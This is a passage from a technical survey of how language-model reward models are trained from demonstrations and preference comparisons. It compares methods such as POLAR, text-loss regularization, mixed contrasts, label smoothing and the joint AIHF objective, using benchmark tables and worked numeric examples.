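Once the policy writes exactly like the expert, the ratio is 1 for every response, so the score that best fits new contrasts is the same for good and bad answers. A reward model trained on such contrasts for long enough would lose what it had learned from earlier ones. The update of Li, Li and colleagues avoids this problem in theory, because its two terms cancel on average when the policy matches the expert, leaving the reward unchanged.

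Li, Li and colleagues found that a single round was enough for a small model. They trained a reward model with a billion parameters on 10,000 responses from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of comparisons, using only the preferred response from each pair. On test data, the resulting policy gave more probability to preferred responses than to rejected ones, while a policy trained by SFT on the same kind of data favoured the rejected responses. This test used the total log-probability of each response, which tends to be lower for longer texts, so differences in length may account for part of the result.

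A separate reward model also scored the new policy higher than SFT, but Li, Li and colleagues had used that same model to select the demonstrations, the 10,000 best of about 160,000 preferred responses. Human comparisons had therefore shaped the demonstrations twice before training began, first through the raters who chose the preferred responses and then through the reward model, which had learned from human preferences.

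They also tested a version that requires less compute, with no separate reward model and the reward computed from the policy's probabilities. It raised a 7-billion-parameter language model's average score on six benchmarks from 59.48 to 61.03, but it leaves no reward model for later comparison training to start from.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues started both the reward model and the policy from a version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had gone through SFT, and took demonstrations from UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues. They then tested the reward model itself on RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the better response higher. Guessing would give 50%.

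| RewardBench category | SFT checkpoint | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37.29 | 83.38 | 79.61 |
| Hard chat | 50.11 | 58.55 | 62.72 |
| Safety | 62.15 | 50.16 | 48.92 |
| Reasoning | 74.08 | 81.70 | 87.88 |
| Average | 55.91 | 68.45 | 69.78 |

The average rose by almost 14 points, but accuracy on safety fell to the level of guessing. A likely reason is that the demonstrations included too few refusals. The better response in a safety pair often depends on whether the model should refuse the request. If nearly every demonstration is a helpful answer, the contrasts provide little evidence about when refusing is better.

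In a second experiment, on summarization, the reward model's accuracy on human comparisons also rose from round to round, although it was never trained on them. GPT-4o preferred the policy's summaries 33% of the time over those of the larger model that supplied the demonstrations, up from 24% after SFT. However, that larger model had been trained using a reward model learned from human comparisons, so the demonstrations again carried preference information to the new reward model.

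Neither team trained these reward models further on human comparisons, and Zeng, Liu and colleagues leave combining their method with the usual pipeline to future work. The two teams' results show that demonstrations can give a reward model a useful initial ranking, but not how many comparisons this would save or whether it would still make a difference after comparison training.

### Learning to tell policies apart

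The log-ratio above suggests a more general form of pretraining. A reward model that can learn from contrasts to tell an expert's responses from one policy's could also learn to tell any two policies apart, without assuming that either is better. Dou and colleagues call this *policy discriminative learning*, or POLAR. Their reward model takes a prompt *x*, a reference response and a candidate response, and gives a high score if the two responses seem to come from the same policy.

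For each prompt, one policy writes two responses, *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, and another policy writes a response *b*. The pretraining loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2)-r(x,a_1,b)\big)$$

where the second argument of *r* is the reference and the third is the candidate. The data needs no human labels, so the researchers could produce it in bulk. They collected 3.6 trillion tokens from 184 policies, made up of 53 pretrained models, 53 chat models and 78 intermediate checkpoints of one further training run. The reward models, with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters, started from pretrained InternLM2.5 models. Pretraining the larger one took 912 processors about 175 hours.

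Comparisons came afterwards. People ranked three responses to each of about 150,000 prompts, and the best response, *y*<sub>1</sub>, became the reference. The reward model then learned to score the second-best response, *y*<sub>2</sub>, above the worst, *y*<sub>3</sub>:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_1,y_2)-r(x,y_1,y_3)\big)$$

For the smaller model, this step took half an hour and raised accuracy on held-out human rankings from 66.3% to 74.0%. Dou and colleagues describe 150,000 examples as far fewer than other reward models need, and one of their tables lists about 40 million for Skywork-Reward-8B. But elsewhere in the paper they give the size of the Skywork data as 80,000 pairs, which would make it the smaller dataset.

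The researchers also trained versions without the policy pretraining, and ordinary reward models with neither the pretraining nor a reference response. All of them used the same human rankings. The table shows how accurately each reward model predicted human rankings, followed by the benchmark average of InternLM3-8B-Instruct after training on that reward model's scores.

| Reward model | Accuracy, 1.8B | Policy's average, 1.8B | Accuracy, 7B | Policy's average, 7B |
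|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.3 | 57.60 | 70.8 | 59.73 |
| Reference response, no policy pretraining | 72.6 | 59.45 | 76.5 | 60.76 |
| Full POLAR | 74.0 | 62.60 | 76.3 | 63.18 |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from showing the reward model a good response for reference. Policy pretraining adds little accuracy, and none at 7 billion parameters. But the pretrained reward models produced better policies, with average scores 2.4 to 3.2 points higher. Tien and colleagues had found a similar mismatch in robotics, where accurate predictions of held-out comparisons did not guarantee good behaviour. A developer who chose a starting checkpoint by accuracy alone would have had no reason to pretrain the larger model.

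POLAR also uses demonstrations differently from the other methods in this section. Its pretraining teaches the reward model to measure how similar responses are, and demonstrations serve as references later, during reinforcement learning. Each of the 1.25 million prompts used in that stage came with a reference response from a strong language model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. SFT on the same responses left InternLM3-8B-Instruct's score almost unchanged at 56.44, so the gain from reinforcement learning did not come simply from having good examples.

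The reference also introduces a bias towards its own style. In an example from Dou and colleagues, the prompt asks how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry" and the reference answers in one short sentence. A reworded correct answer scored −1.3. A correct answer that first counted through the letters scored −6.5, and wrong answers scored between −9.3 and −10.9 (one of these had the right total after a wrong count). The model ranked the answers sensibly but penalized the longer correct answer heavily for differing in style from the reference. The method also needs a reference for every training prompt, which adds to the cost.

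### How long the starting point lasts

Once comparison training begins, nothing in its loss protects what the reward model learned from demonstrations. A simple case shows what determines how much survives. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and training is close enough to the best fit for the loss to be roughly quadratic. For any one combination of weights, the distance from the value that fits the comparisons best shrinks at each step:

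$$\text{distance after } t \text{ steps}=(1-\eta c)^t\times\text{distance at the start}$$

Here η is the learning rate, the size of each training step, and *c* measures how strongly the comparisons constrain that combination. If η*c* is 0.01, 37% of the initial distance remains after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. If η*c* is 0.0001, 95% remains after 500 steps. If the comparisons don't constrain the combination at all, *c* is zero and its starting value never changes.

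This is partly what a developer would want, since the demonstrations keep their influence where the comparisons provide no evidence. In DemPref, however, the rationality coefficients set the balance between the two sources. With a warm start, the balance depends on the learning rate and on when training stops, neither of which measures how reliable the demonstrator was. A real network also departs from the formula because its features change during training, so a step that improves the scores of emails can alter the scores of computer programs that no rater has compared.

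The experiments are consistent with some loss of this kind but don't isolate it. Askell and colleagues trained on the final comparisons with 32 pairs per step and a tenth of the preceding stage's learning rate. One pass through 500 pairs therefore takes about 16 steps, and one through 5,000 takes about 156. The benefit of their extra stage was smaller after the longer training. Comparison training may have overwritten what the model had learned earlier, or the model may have learned the same things from the additional comparisons, making the extra stage unnecessary.

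In POLAR, comparison training took about 470 steps, at a learning rate close to the one used in pretraining. Dou and colleagues tried several settings and chose one that avoided over-optimization. The smaller model's accuracy rose in ten of twelve categories, but on reasoning it fell from 92.3% to 69.2%, almost exactly the score of the version that had skipped policy pretraining. This looks like forgetting, but the drop may amount to three questions. Nearly all the reported reasoning scores are multiples of one thirteenth, which suggests that the category has only 13 questions.

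A lower learning rate or fewer steps would keep the model closer to its starting weights, but would also limit what it learns from the raters. Askell and colleagues kept the imitation loss during the final comparison training instead of relying on the starting weights alone, so the better text in each pair still served as a demonstration.

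## Adding a demonstration term to the reward model's loss

A text-prediction loss, like the imitation loss that Askell and colleagues kept, lets demonstrations influence the reward model throughout comparison training. Mixing demonstration contrasts into the comparison batches does the same. In both cases the policy stays fixed while the reward model trains.

### Predicting text and scoring it with one network

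An early use of the text-prediction loss was in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), where Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a *verifier*, a network that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. They fine-tuned a language model on 7,500 school problems with human-written solutions, used it to generate 100 new solutions to each problem, and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer. The verifier learned to predict these labels and, like the language model, the text of solutions. They repeated the text data 100 times to get equal amounts of both kinds of data, and added the two losses without a weight.

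Cobbe and colleagues call the text loss "a strict improvement" over training on the labels alone. They reason that a verifier that models the language of solutions better should also be better at telling good solutions from bad ones. Verifiers still did not help when the set of problems was small, which the researchers attribute to the network memorizing the correct answers.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, applied the same idea to reward models trained on comparisons, to prevent damage from the new value head. When a comparison favours A, training moves A's vector *h*(*x*, *A*) by an amount proportional to (1 − *P*)*v*, where *P* is the predicted probability that A wins and *v* is the head's weight vector. These weights are random at first, so the early steps push the network's vectors in an arbitrary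 direction and can distort features the network learned from text.

Those features determine how a judgment carries over to new responses. According to *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), how a training step changes an unseen response's score depends mainly on how similar that response's vector is to the vectors of the training responses.

Yang and colleagues keep the output layer that predicts the next token and attach the reward head beside it, so both read the same vectors. The loss is

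$$\mathcal L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{comparison}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{text}},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{text}}=-\log\sigma\big(0.1\,\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\big)$$

where *y<sub>w</sub>* is the preferred response in the pair and π is the distribution given by the text output layer. The preferred response again serves as the demonstration, so the method needs no extra data. The default α is 0.01. Dividing the loss by 1 − α puts it in the form of a comparison loss plus a demonstration term, with a demonstration weight *w* of about 0.0101.

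Even at this small weight, the text loss can noticeably affect the total. A response of 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 has a text loss of about 10, so it contributes 0.10, while a comparison in which the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred contributes 0.69. For a response this improbable, the text loss is almost exactly a tenth of the ordinary SFT loss, which probably explains why the ordinary SFT loss worked about as well when the researchers lowered α to 0.001.

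### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar comparisons

Yang and colleagues trained reward models on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of comparisons, starting from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They tested them on held-out pairs from that collection and on two outside datasets: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and human judgments from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly. For the "frozen" model, they trained only the reward head.

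| Training comparisons | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Comparison loss only | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | With text loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Comparison loss only | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Comparison loss only | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
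| 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 comparisons, training the whole network on the comparison loss did worse on HHH-Alignment than keeping its features fixed, as the distortion account predicts, but made no difference on MT-Bench. The text loss helped at every size, and it helped more on the outside datasets than on familiar pairs. With the text loss, a model trained on 40,000 comparisons beat the plain model trained on 400,000 on both outside datasets, though not on Unified-Feedback.

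A 7-billion-parameter reward model showed a similar pattern on RewardBench. The text loss raised its average score from 68.2 to 78.3 with 40,000 comparisons, and from 76.3 to 79.5 with 400,000. With 400,000 comparisons, an ensemble averaging three separately trained smaller models was also a strong alternative. It scored 76.8 on HHH-Alignment and 73.7 on MT-Bench, but it requires three training runs.

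In earlier work, a reward model's accuracy had poorly predicted the quality of the resulting policy, so Yang and colleagues also optimized policies against these rewards. They used a separate reward model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, in place of human judgment. It labelled 20,000 comparisons for training the smaller reward models and later scored the responses those models favoured. In *best-of-n* selection, the policy writes *n* responses and the reward model picks one. With up to 405 responses per prompt, the separate model's scores reached about 0.5 for responses picked by the plain 7-billion-parameter reward model and 1.5 for those picked by the model with the text loss.

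Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. The stand-in judge's scores soon fell for policies trained on plain reward models, even as the rewards being optimized rose, but kept rising for policies whose reward models were trained with the text loss. With small reward models, GPT-4o preferred the text-loss policy on 68 of 100 prompts and the plain one on 27. With larger reward models, the counts were 73 and 21. The researchers made the test severe by setting the KL coefficient to zero, which removes the penalty that normally limits such over-optimization, so the benefit may be smaller in an ordinary pipeline.

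### Where the benefit comes from

Yang and colleagues tested whether the preferred responses help because they are good or just because they are text. They replaced the responses with an equal number of passages from a general pretraining collection of web pages, papers and books. With 400,000 comparisons, the passages worked about as well as the preferred responses. With 40,000, accuracy on MT-Bench was almost as high as with preferred responses, but accuracy on HHH-Alignment was 74.5%, halfway between the plain model's 70.3% and the 78.7% reached with preferred responses. Much of the gain therefore doesn't depend on anyone having judged the text to be good.

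The researchers' own derivation points to a term that would use the demonstrations more directly. They start from a reward model that fits the comparisons while leaving an adversarial policy as little as possible to gain. Under some further assumptions, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal L_{\text{comparison}}-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[r(x,y_w)\big]+\gamma\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\log Z(x)\big]$$

where γ sets the strength of the added terms and *Z*(*x*) is the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. Apart from a constant, the two added terms are the negative log-likelihood of *y<sub>w</sub>* as a demonstration, multiplied by γλ. This version would train the reward itself on demonstrations. Yang and colleagues set it aside because *Z* is too expensive to compute, and let a separate text output layer take the place of the policy that the reward implies.

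Another variant drops *Z* and rewards high scores for preferred responses through the term −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y<sub>w</sub>*)). With 40,000 comparisons, accuracy on HHH-Alignment fell from 70.3% to 70.0%, and the RewardBench average from 64.5 to 63.2. With 400,000, some tests improved slightly. The weak result is unsurprising, because without *Z* the model can reduce the added term by raising every score.

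### Later tests of the text loss

Results from 2025 are less favourable. In *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained the 2-billion-parameter model with the text loss and obtained RewardBench averages of 73.0 with 40,000 comparisons and 73.2 with 400,000. Yang and colleagues had reported 69.5 and 71.5. The rerun supports the claim that the method works with little data but doesn't confirm the size of the gain, because Zhou and colleagues did not retrain the plain model. With 40,000 comparisons, nearly all the difference between the two teams' averages came from the safety category, where accuracy was 80.8% in the rerun and 65.4% in the original. Such large variation between runs makes gains of a few points hard to interpret.

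Yang and colleagues had optimized their policies on prompts from the same collection as the reward model's training data. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead trained reward models on Skywork and took prompts from a different collection, Unified-Feedback. With the text loss, the stand-in judge's scores still rose during reinforcement learning, but in best-of-*n* selection they fell as *n* grew.

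Zhang, Liu and colleagues found the method sensitive to the weight α. Accuracy ranged from about 45% to 65% as they varied it, and was below that of the plain reward model at every value they tried. They blame a conflict between predicting text and scoring it. Yang and colleagues had also found that accuracy on outside data fell at an α of 0.1, but that a range of smaller values improved it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, in which the second output predicts ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity, so they had less reason to search for the best α. Even so, a developer can't assume that a value tuned on one dataset will suit another.

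### Mixing contrasts into the comparisons

The text loss changes the network's vectors but has no gradient with respect to the value head. Suppose raters have compared only the blunt email B with email C, and neither contains an apology. Training on the text of the polite email A may help the network represent apologies, but it does not train the model to score them highly. A loss that compares A with B or C does, because it falls only if A's score rises relative to the other email's.

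Let *y<sub>E</sub>* be a demonstration and *y′* a response from the fixed policy. With *m* human comparisons and *n* contrasts, the combined loss is

$$-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)\;-\;\frac{w}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_j,y_{E,j})-r(x_j,y'_j)\big)$$

where *y<sub>l</sub>* is the rejected response. If a developer simply shuffles the two kinds of pair together and averages over each batch, the mixing ratio sets the weight. With six comparisons and two contrasts, the batch average is three quarters of the mean comparison loss plus one quarter of the mean contrast loss, so *w* is 2/6, or one third. Four of each would make *w* equal to 1. So would keeping the original batch and counting each contrast three times.

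Although the ratio fixes the weight, the contrasts' share of the training still varies with the score gaps. Suppose the preferred response leads by 1 in all six comparisons, and the demonstration trails by 0.5 in both contrasts. The push on each pair's score gap, which is 1 minus the predicted probability of the labelled winner, is then 0.27 for a comparison and 0.62 for a contrast. The contrasts make up a quarter of the batch but supply 44% of the total push. If the demonstrations later lead by 4 while the comparisons stay the same, that share drops to 2%. Contrasts that the network can easily recognize, perhaps from the style of the writing, therefore soon have little effect on training, even at a constant *w*.

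The mixing ratio also set the weight of the automatic comparisons in Atari. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) sets the weight explicitly for language models. It holds the policy fixed while updating the reward model, and its loss is the loss on contrasts plus a coefficient times the loss on human comparisons, so *w* is 1 divided by that coefficient. Expert responses cost more than judgments, so there were far fewer contrasts than comparisons, and the coefficient had to be larger to prevent overfitting to the contrasts. If *w* is 1 and there are 1,000 contrasts and 50,000 comparisons, each contrast counts as much as 50 comparisons. The paper reports gains in helpfulness and harmlessness, but the full method also keeps updating the policy, so these gains don't isolate the effect of mixing.

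### When the assumed label is wrong

Zeng, Viano and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that the demonstration wins a contrast if the expert data are good. The quality of the policy matters too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that the source of the rejected response determines which distinctions a reward model can learn, and that pairs of very similar responses tend to have noisy labels. If a policy already writes emails as good as the expert's, contrasts can only teach the reward model to favour whatever else sets the expert's emails apart, such as their length.

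The Bradley–Terry loss makes these errors worse because its gradient is largest on pairs that the model ranks against their labels, as *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) also notes. If the policy's response is better by 2 points and the reward model correctly scores it that way, the loss pushes the model away from the correct ranking, with a gradient on the score difference of 0.88 out of a maximum of 1.

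*Label smoothing* allows for a probability ε that the label is wrong. For a score gap Δ between the demonstration and the policy's response, the loss is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The smoothed loss is smallest when σ(Δ) = 1 − ε. With ε at 0.1, the gap that minimizes it is 2.2 instead of infinite. In the student example, contrasts alone would then put A 2.2 points above both B and C, although the true gaps are 2 and 1. The researcher's choice of ε sets the size of the gap. Smoothing also helps little with the mislabelled pair just described, reducing the push from 0.88 to 0.78.

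Yang and colleagues tested smoothing on ordinary comparisons. With 40,000 comparisons, it lowered the smaller model's RewardBench average from 64.5 to 61.1 but raised the larger model's from 68.2 to 72.1. Policies optimized against the larger smoothed model still exploited it quickly.

Adding a *margin* replaces Δ with Δ − *m* in the Bradley–Terry loss, so the preferred response needs a larger lead in reward before the gradient shrinks. A fixed positive margin would strengthen the effect of every wrong label. The margin would have to be large where the policy's response is clearly worse and close to zero where it is nearly as good, which requires a separate estimate of quality. Even with a margin of zero, the loss still favours the demonstration.

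Filtering removes doubtful contrasts altogether. For example, a developer could first train a reward model on human comparisons, then drop every contrast in which that model scores the policy's response at least as high as the demonstration. This removes the mislabeled contrasts that would affect training most, but it also discards contrasts that could have corrected the first model's mistakes. It is safer to have raters judge a random sample of the contrasts. If they prefer the policy's response in 15% of the sample, 0.15 is a reasonable value for ε, and the developer can add the judged pairs to the human comparisons.

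## One likelihood for both sources, with the policy solved inside it

Comparing demonstrations with a fixed policy's responses has little further effect on the reward model once it can distinguish the two, so Li and colleagues update the policy along with the reward. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), fits one reward to both demonstrations and preference comparisons by maximum likelihood, and keeps moving the policy towards the best one for that reward.

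### The objective

AIHF looks for the reward *r* that solves

$$\max_{r}\;\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log \pi_r(y\mid x)\big]\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal P}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi_r=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations 𝒟, multiplied by the demonstration weight *w*. The second is the average log-likelihood of the comparisons 𝒫, in which *y<sub>w</sub>* was preferred to *y<sub>l</sub>*. The last line makes this a *bilevel* problem, with one optimization inside another. To evaluate a candidate reward, the algorithm must find the best policy for it and then compute how probable the demonstrations are under that policy.

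If *w* is 0, the demonstrations have no effect, so one can fit the reward to the comparisons first and then optimize a policy, as in the two-stage pipeline.

### Two gradients

Bilevel problems are usually expensive because a change in the outer variable also changes the inner solution, and tracking that effect takes second derivatives. The Boltzmann formula avoids this. Let *V<sub>r</sub>*(*x*) be the highest value that the penalized objective can reach for prompt *x*. It equals λ times the logarithm of the formula's denominator, so

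$$\log\pi_r(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)-V_r(x)}{\lambda}$$

A small change in the reward changes both the scores of the policy's responses and which policy is best. The shift in the best policy has no first-order effect on *V<sub>r</sub>*, because the policy is already optimal. The gradient of *V<sub>r</sub>* is therefore the average of ∇*r* over the policy's responses. This gives the update from the first section, which raises the demonstration's reward and lowers that of the policy's own samples, both in proportion to 1/λ. In a robot task, every situation along the way has its own value. These values cancel between successive steps, leaving the demonstration's total reward minus the average total reward of the policy's trajectories.

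For a comparison with reward gap Δ = *r*(*x*, *y<sub>w</sub>*) − *r*(*x*, *y<sub>l</sub>*), the gradient is

$$\nabla\log\sigma(\Delta)=\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\big(\nabla r(x,y_w)-\nabla r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The factor in front is the shrinking push described in the previous section, which falls to 0.02 when the preferred response leads by 4.

The demonstration gradient has no such factor. A demonstration that scores 4 points above the policy's sample gets the same push as one that scores 4 points below it, so the reward of the polite email A would grow without limit if the policy stayed fixed. When the policy is updated, it writes A more often as A's reward rises, and the two terms begin to cancel. If experts write A 70% of the time and the policy writes it 53% of the time, the average push on A's score is 0.17/λ. The push reaches zero when the percentages match.

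### Alternating between policy and reward

Li and colleagues repeat these steps:

1. Improve the policy for the current reward with reinforcement learning.
2. Draw a demonstration *y<sub>E</sub>* and a response *y′* from the improved policy.
3. Draw a comparison from the dataset.
4. Change the reward model's weights by a small step in the direction

$$g=w\big(\nabla r(x,y_E)-\nabla r(x,y')\big)+\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\big(\nabla r(x,y_w)-\nabla r(x,y_l)\big)$$

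Single samples replace the averages, which adds noise but no systematic error. Drawing *y′* from the current policy instead of the best policy for the current reward is a more serious approximation.

The formula for *g* also lacks the factor 1/λ, which appears in Li and colleagues' proof of the gradient but not in their statement of the result or in the algorithm. The algorithm therefore gives the demonstration likelihood an effective weight of *w*λ. If λ is 0.1, a nominal weight of 1 acts like 0.1. Changing λ also changes the balance between the two sources.

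Li and colleagues did not have the hardware to run PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a 7-billion-parameter model. Instead, they had the policy write several responses to each prompt, scored them with the reward model, and trained the policy to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one. In their 2026 tutorial, Zeng and colleagues simplify the procedure further for the AIHF reward model they test. A fixed base model writes the losing responses, so training does not alternate between the reward model and the policy, and the method amounts to adding the resulting pairs to the preference comparisons.

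### What the convergence theorem promises

Li and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the alternation converges even though the policy always lags behind the reward. Each policy update shrinks the distance to the best policy by a fixed factor, the discount γ, while each reward update adds a small amount to it. If γ is 0.9 and each reward update adds at most 0.01, the long-run distance is at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. Smaller reward steps lower this bound but slow down the learning.

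The best compromise in the theorem is a step size proportional to 1/√*K* for a run of *K* iterations. The theorem then bounds the averages over the run of two quantities, the largest difference in log-probability between the current policy and the best policy for the current reward, and the squared length of the objective's gradient. Both bounds shrink at the rate 1/√*K*, so a run 100 times as long makes them ten times smaller.

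A small gradient means that the reward is near a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the fit. If each response's reward can be set independently, the objective is concave, so such a point is the best fit overall. If a neural network computes the reward, such a point may be a poor fit.

The theorem has little relevance to language models in practice. Its proof assumes an exact policy update in every situation, which PPO does not provide. One constant in the bound grows with the square root of the number of situation–action pairs. For 100-token responses and a vocabulary of 128,000, that square root has more than 250 digits. The proof also assumes that the system can get from any situation to any other under every policy, but a text that only grows can't return to an earlier state.

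### Pooling data or adding rewards

To explain why a joint fit should beat the pipeline, Li and colleagues analyse a case they can solve exactly, with a short list of possible responses, each with its own free reward. The joint fit uses a uniform reference policy, and the same λ applies to the demonstrators, the raters and the pipeline's final step.

SFT then copies the frequencies in the demonstrations. One can write that policy as the Boltzmann policy for some reward *R*<sub>𝒟</sub>, even though nobody fitted a reward to the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning multiplies it by exp(*R*<sub>𝒫</sub>/λ), where *R*<sub>𝒫</sub> is the reward fitted to the comparisons. The result is

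$$\pi_{\text{two-stage}}(y)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{R_{\mathcal D}(y)+R_{\mathcal P}(y)}{\lambda}\Big)$$

So the pipeline adds two separately estimated rewards, whereas the joint method fits one reward to the pooled data.

The difference is easiest to see with two responses. Under the paper's assumptions, a demonstration and a comparison are then the same event, a choice of response 1 with probability *p*. Suppose 50 of 100 demonstrations and 6 of 10 comparisons favour response 1. The pooled log-likelihood is 56 log *p* + 54 log(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 56/110, or 0.509. In the pipeline, SFT gives odds of 1 to 1, and the comparisons multiply these by 6/4. The policy then writes response 1 with probability 0.60, the same share as in the ten comparisons, because the hundred demonstrations do nothing to moderate their effect.

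| Demonstrations of response 1 | Comparisons won by response 1 | Joint fit | Two-stage pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 6 of 10 | 0.509 | 0.60 |
| 6 of 10 | 50 of 100 | 0.509 | 0.60 |
| 60 of 100 | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The first two rows are Li and colleagues' examples, and the third follows from their formulas. In the third row both sources give 60%, so pooling leaves the estimate at 0.60. The pipeline counts the same preference twice, multiplying odds of 1.5 by 1.5 to get odds of 2.25, or a probability of 0.69.

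These figures weight every observation equally. The objective above averages each source separately, so equal weighting requires setting the demonstration weight *w* to the ratio of the sample sizes, which is 10 in the first row. With *w* = 1, the joint fit in that row would be 0.55.

Pooling also reduces random error. If the true probability is 0.5, the standard error is 0.050 from 100 demonstrations, 0.158 from 10 comparisons and 0.048 from all 110 observations. The pipeline's standard error is about 0.17, larger than that of either source alone, because the errors of the two estimated rewards add up.

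### Closer to the data, or better behaved?

In both of the paper's two-response examples, the responses are equally good, so a policy that writes response 1 with probability 0.60 gets the same reward as one that writes it with probability 0.50. The joint fit is better only at matching how often people would choose each response.

The pipeline can earn a higher average reward than the joint fit. In the three-answer email example with unlimited data, the joint fit recovers the right reward, and its policy copies the expert and earns an average of 1.35. The pipeline starts from the same copy and applies the reward a second time, so it writes the polite answer 80% of the time and earns 1.76.

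Counting a preference twice is thus an error in estimating the human distribution, but it also sharpens the policy, which may be what the developer wants. A developer could avoid the error and still get a sharper policy by fitting the reward jointly and then training a separate final policy with a smaller λ.

### The KL coefficient and the noise level

The comparison between the two methods also depends on fixing λ, which developers normally tune. In the first row of the table, the pipeline would match the joint fit if λ were about 11 in the final step. In the second row, no value of λ would help, because the comparisons are evenly split. *R*<sub>𝒫</sub> therefore scores both responses equally, and the policy keeps the 0.60 that SFT learned from ten demonstrations. In the third row, the pipeline approaches 0.60 only as λ becomes very large, and at λ = 0.1 it reaches 0.99.

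In the joint fit, λ also describes how noisy the demonstrator is, so developers can no longer lower it just to let the policy move further from the reference. With the data of the third row, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 leaves the policy at about 0.60 and shrinks the reward gap between the responses from 0.41 to 0.04. A lower λ means a less noisy demonstrator, and one who still chose response 2 in 40% of cases must have seen little difference between the responses.

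Simple pooling also requires demonstrators and raters to be equally noisy. Suppose the true reward gap is 0.41 and demonstrators choose response 1 60% of the time, but raters are four times as sensitive to the gap and choose it 84% of the time. With 100 observations of each kind, the pooled rate is 72%, which implies a reward gap of 0.93. This is more than twice the true gap, even though both groups want the same thing. Separate rationality coefficients would fix this if the researcher knew their ratio. If the groups want different things, the pooled estimate is a compromise that depends on how much data each group supplied.

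### When the reference policy has already seen the demonstrations

The exact analysis uses a uniform reference policy for the joint fit, but in practice the reference is often an SFT model. Li and colleagues took the demonstrations for their 7-billion-parameter experiment from UltraChat, and according to Zeng and colleagues, the starting model had already been trained with SFT on that dataset.

If the reference policy already matches the demonstrations perfectly, a constant reward explains them best, because any difference in reward would move the policy away from them. The demonstration term then penalizes differences in reward instead of showing which responses are better.

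With the data in the third row and an SFT reference of 0.60, the joint fit gives a policy of 0.61 and still avoids the pipeline's double counting. But the fitted reward gap is only 0.04, compared with 0.41 under a uniform reference. Reusing this reward to train a policy from a different starting point would lose most of the information from the demonstrations, because that information is stored in the reference policy.

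### Fifty actions, five of them never demonstrated

In a second example, about coverage, Li and colleagues use 50 possible actions whose true rewards follow a bell curve so wide that the best and worst differ by only 0.006. An expert who follows the Boltzmann model would therefore choose each action almost exactly 2% of the time. The researchers drew 2,000 demonstrations from only the first 45 actions and simulated 200 comparisons for every pair among all 50. They repeated the experiment 100 times.

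SFT gives the five missing actions a probability of zero and the others about 2.2% each. The pipeline can't repair this, because zero multiplied by any exponential is still zero. Under the paper's formula, the joint fit gives each missing action about 1.97%.

However, 50 actions make 1,225 pairs, so with 200 comparisons per pair there were 245,000 comparisons and only 2,000 demonstrations. Pooling reduces the error from missing demonstrations but doesn't remove it, because an action's absence from the demonstrations still counts as evidence against it in the likelihood. The comparisons alone would therefore have done slightly better than the joint fit. With two comparisons per pair, the two datasets would be of similar size, and the joint fit would give each missing action only about 0.9%, less than half its true probability.

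The example also makes the pipeline look worse than it would with a neural network, which never assigns a probability of exactly zero. If a missing response has a small probability and a high enough reward, reinforcement learning can in principle raise that probability.

### The weighted-average formula beyond two responses

Li and colleagues describe the joint policy as a weighted average of the policy from demonstrations alone, π<sub>𝒟</sub>, and the policy from comparisons alone, π<sub>𝒫</sub>. With two responses this is exact, and the weights are the shares of the data. For longer lists they give

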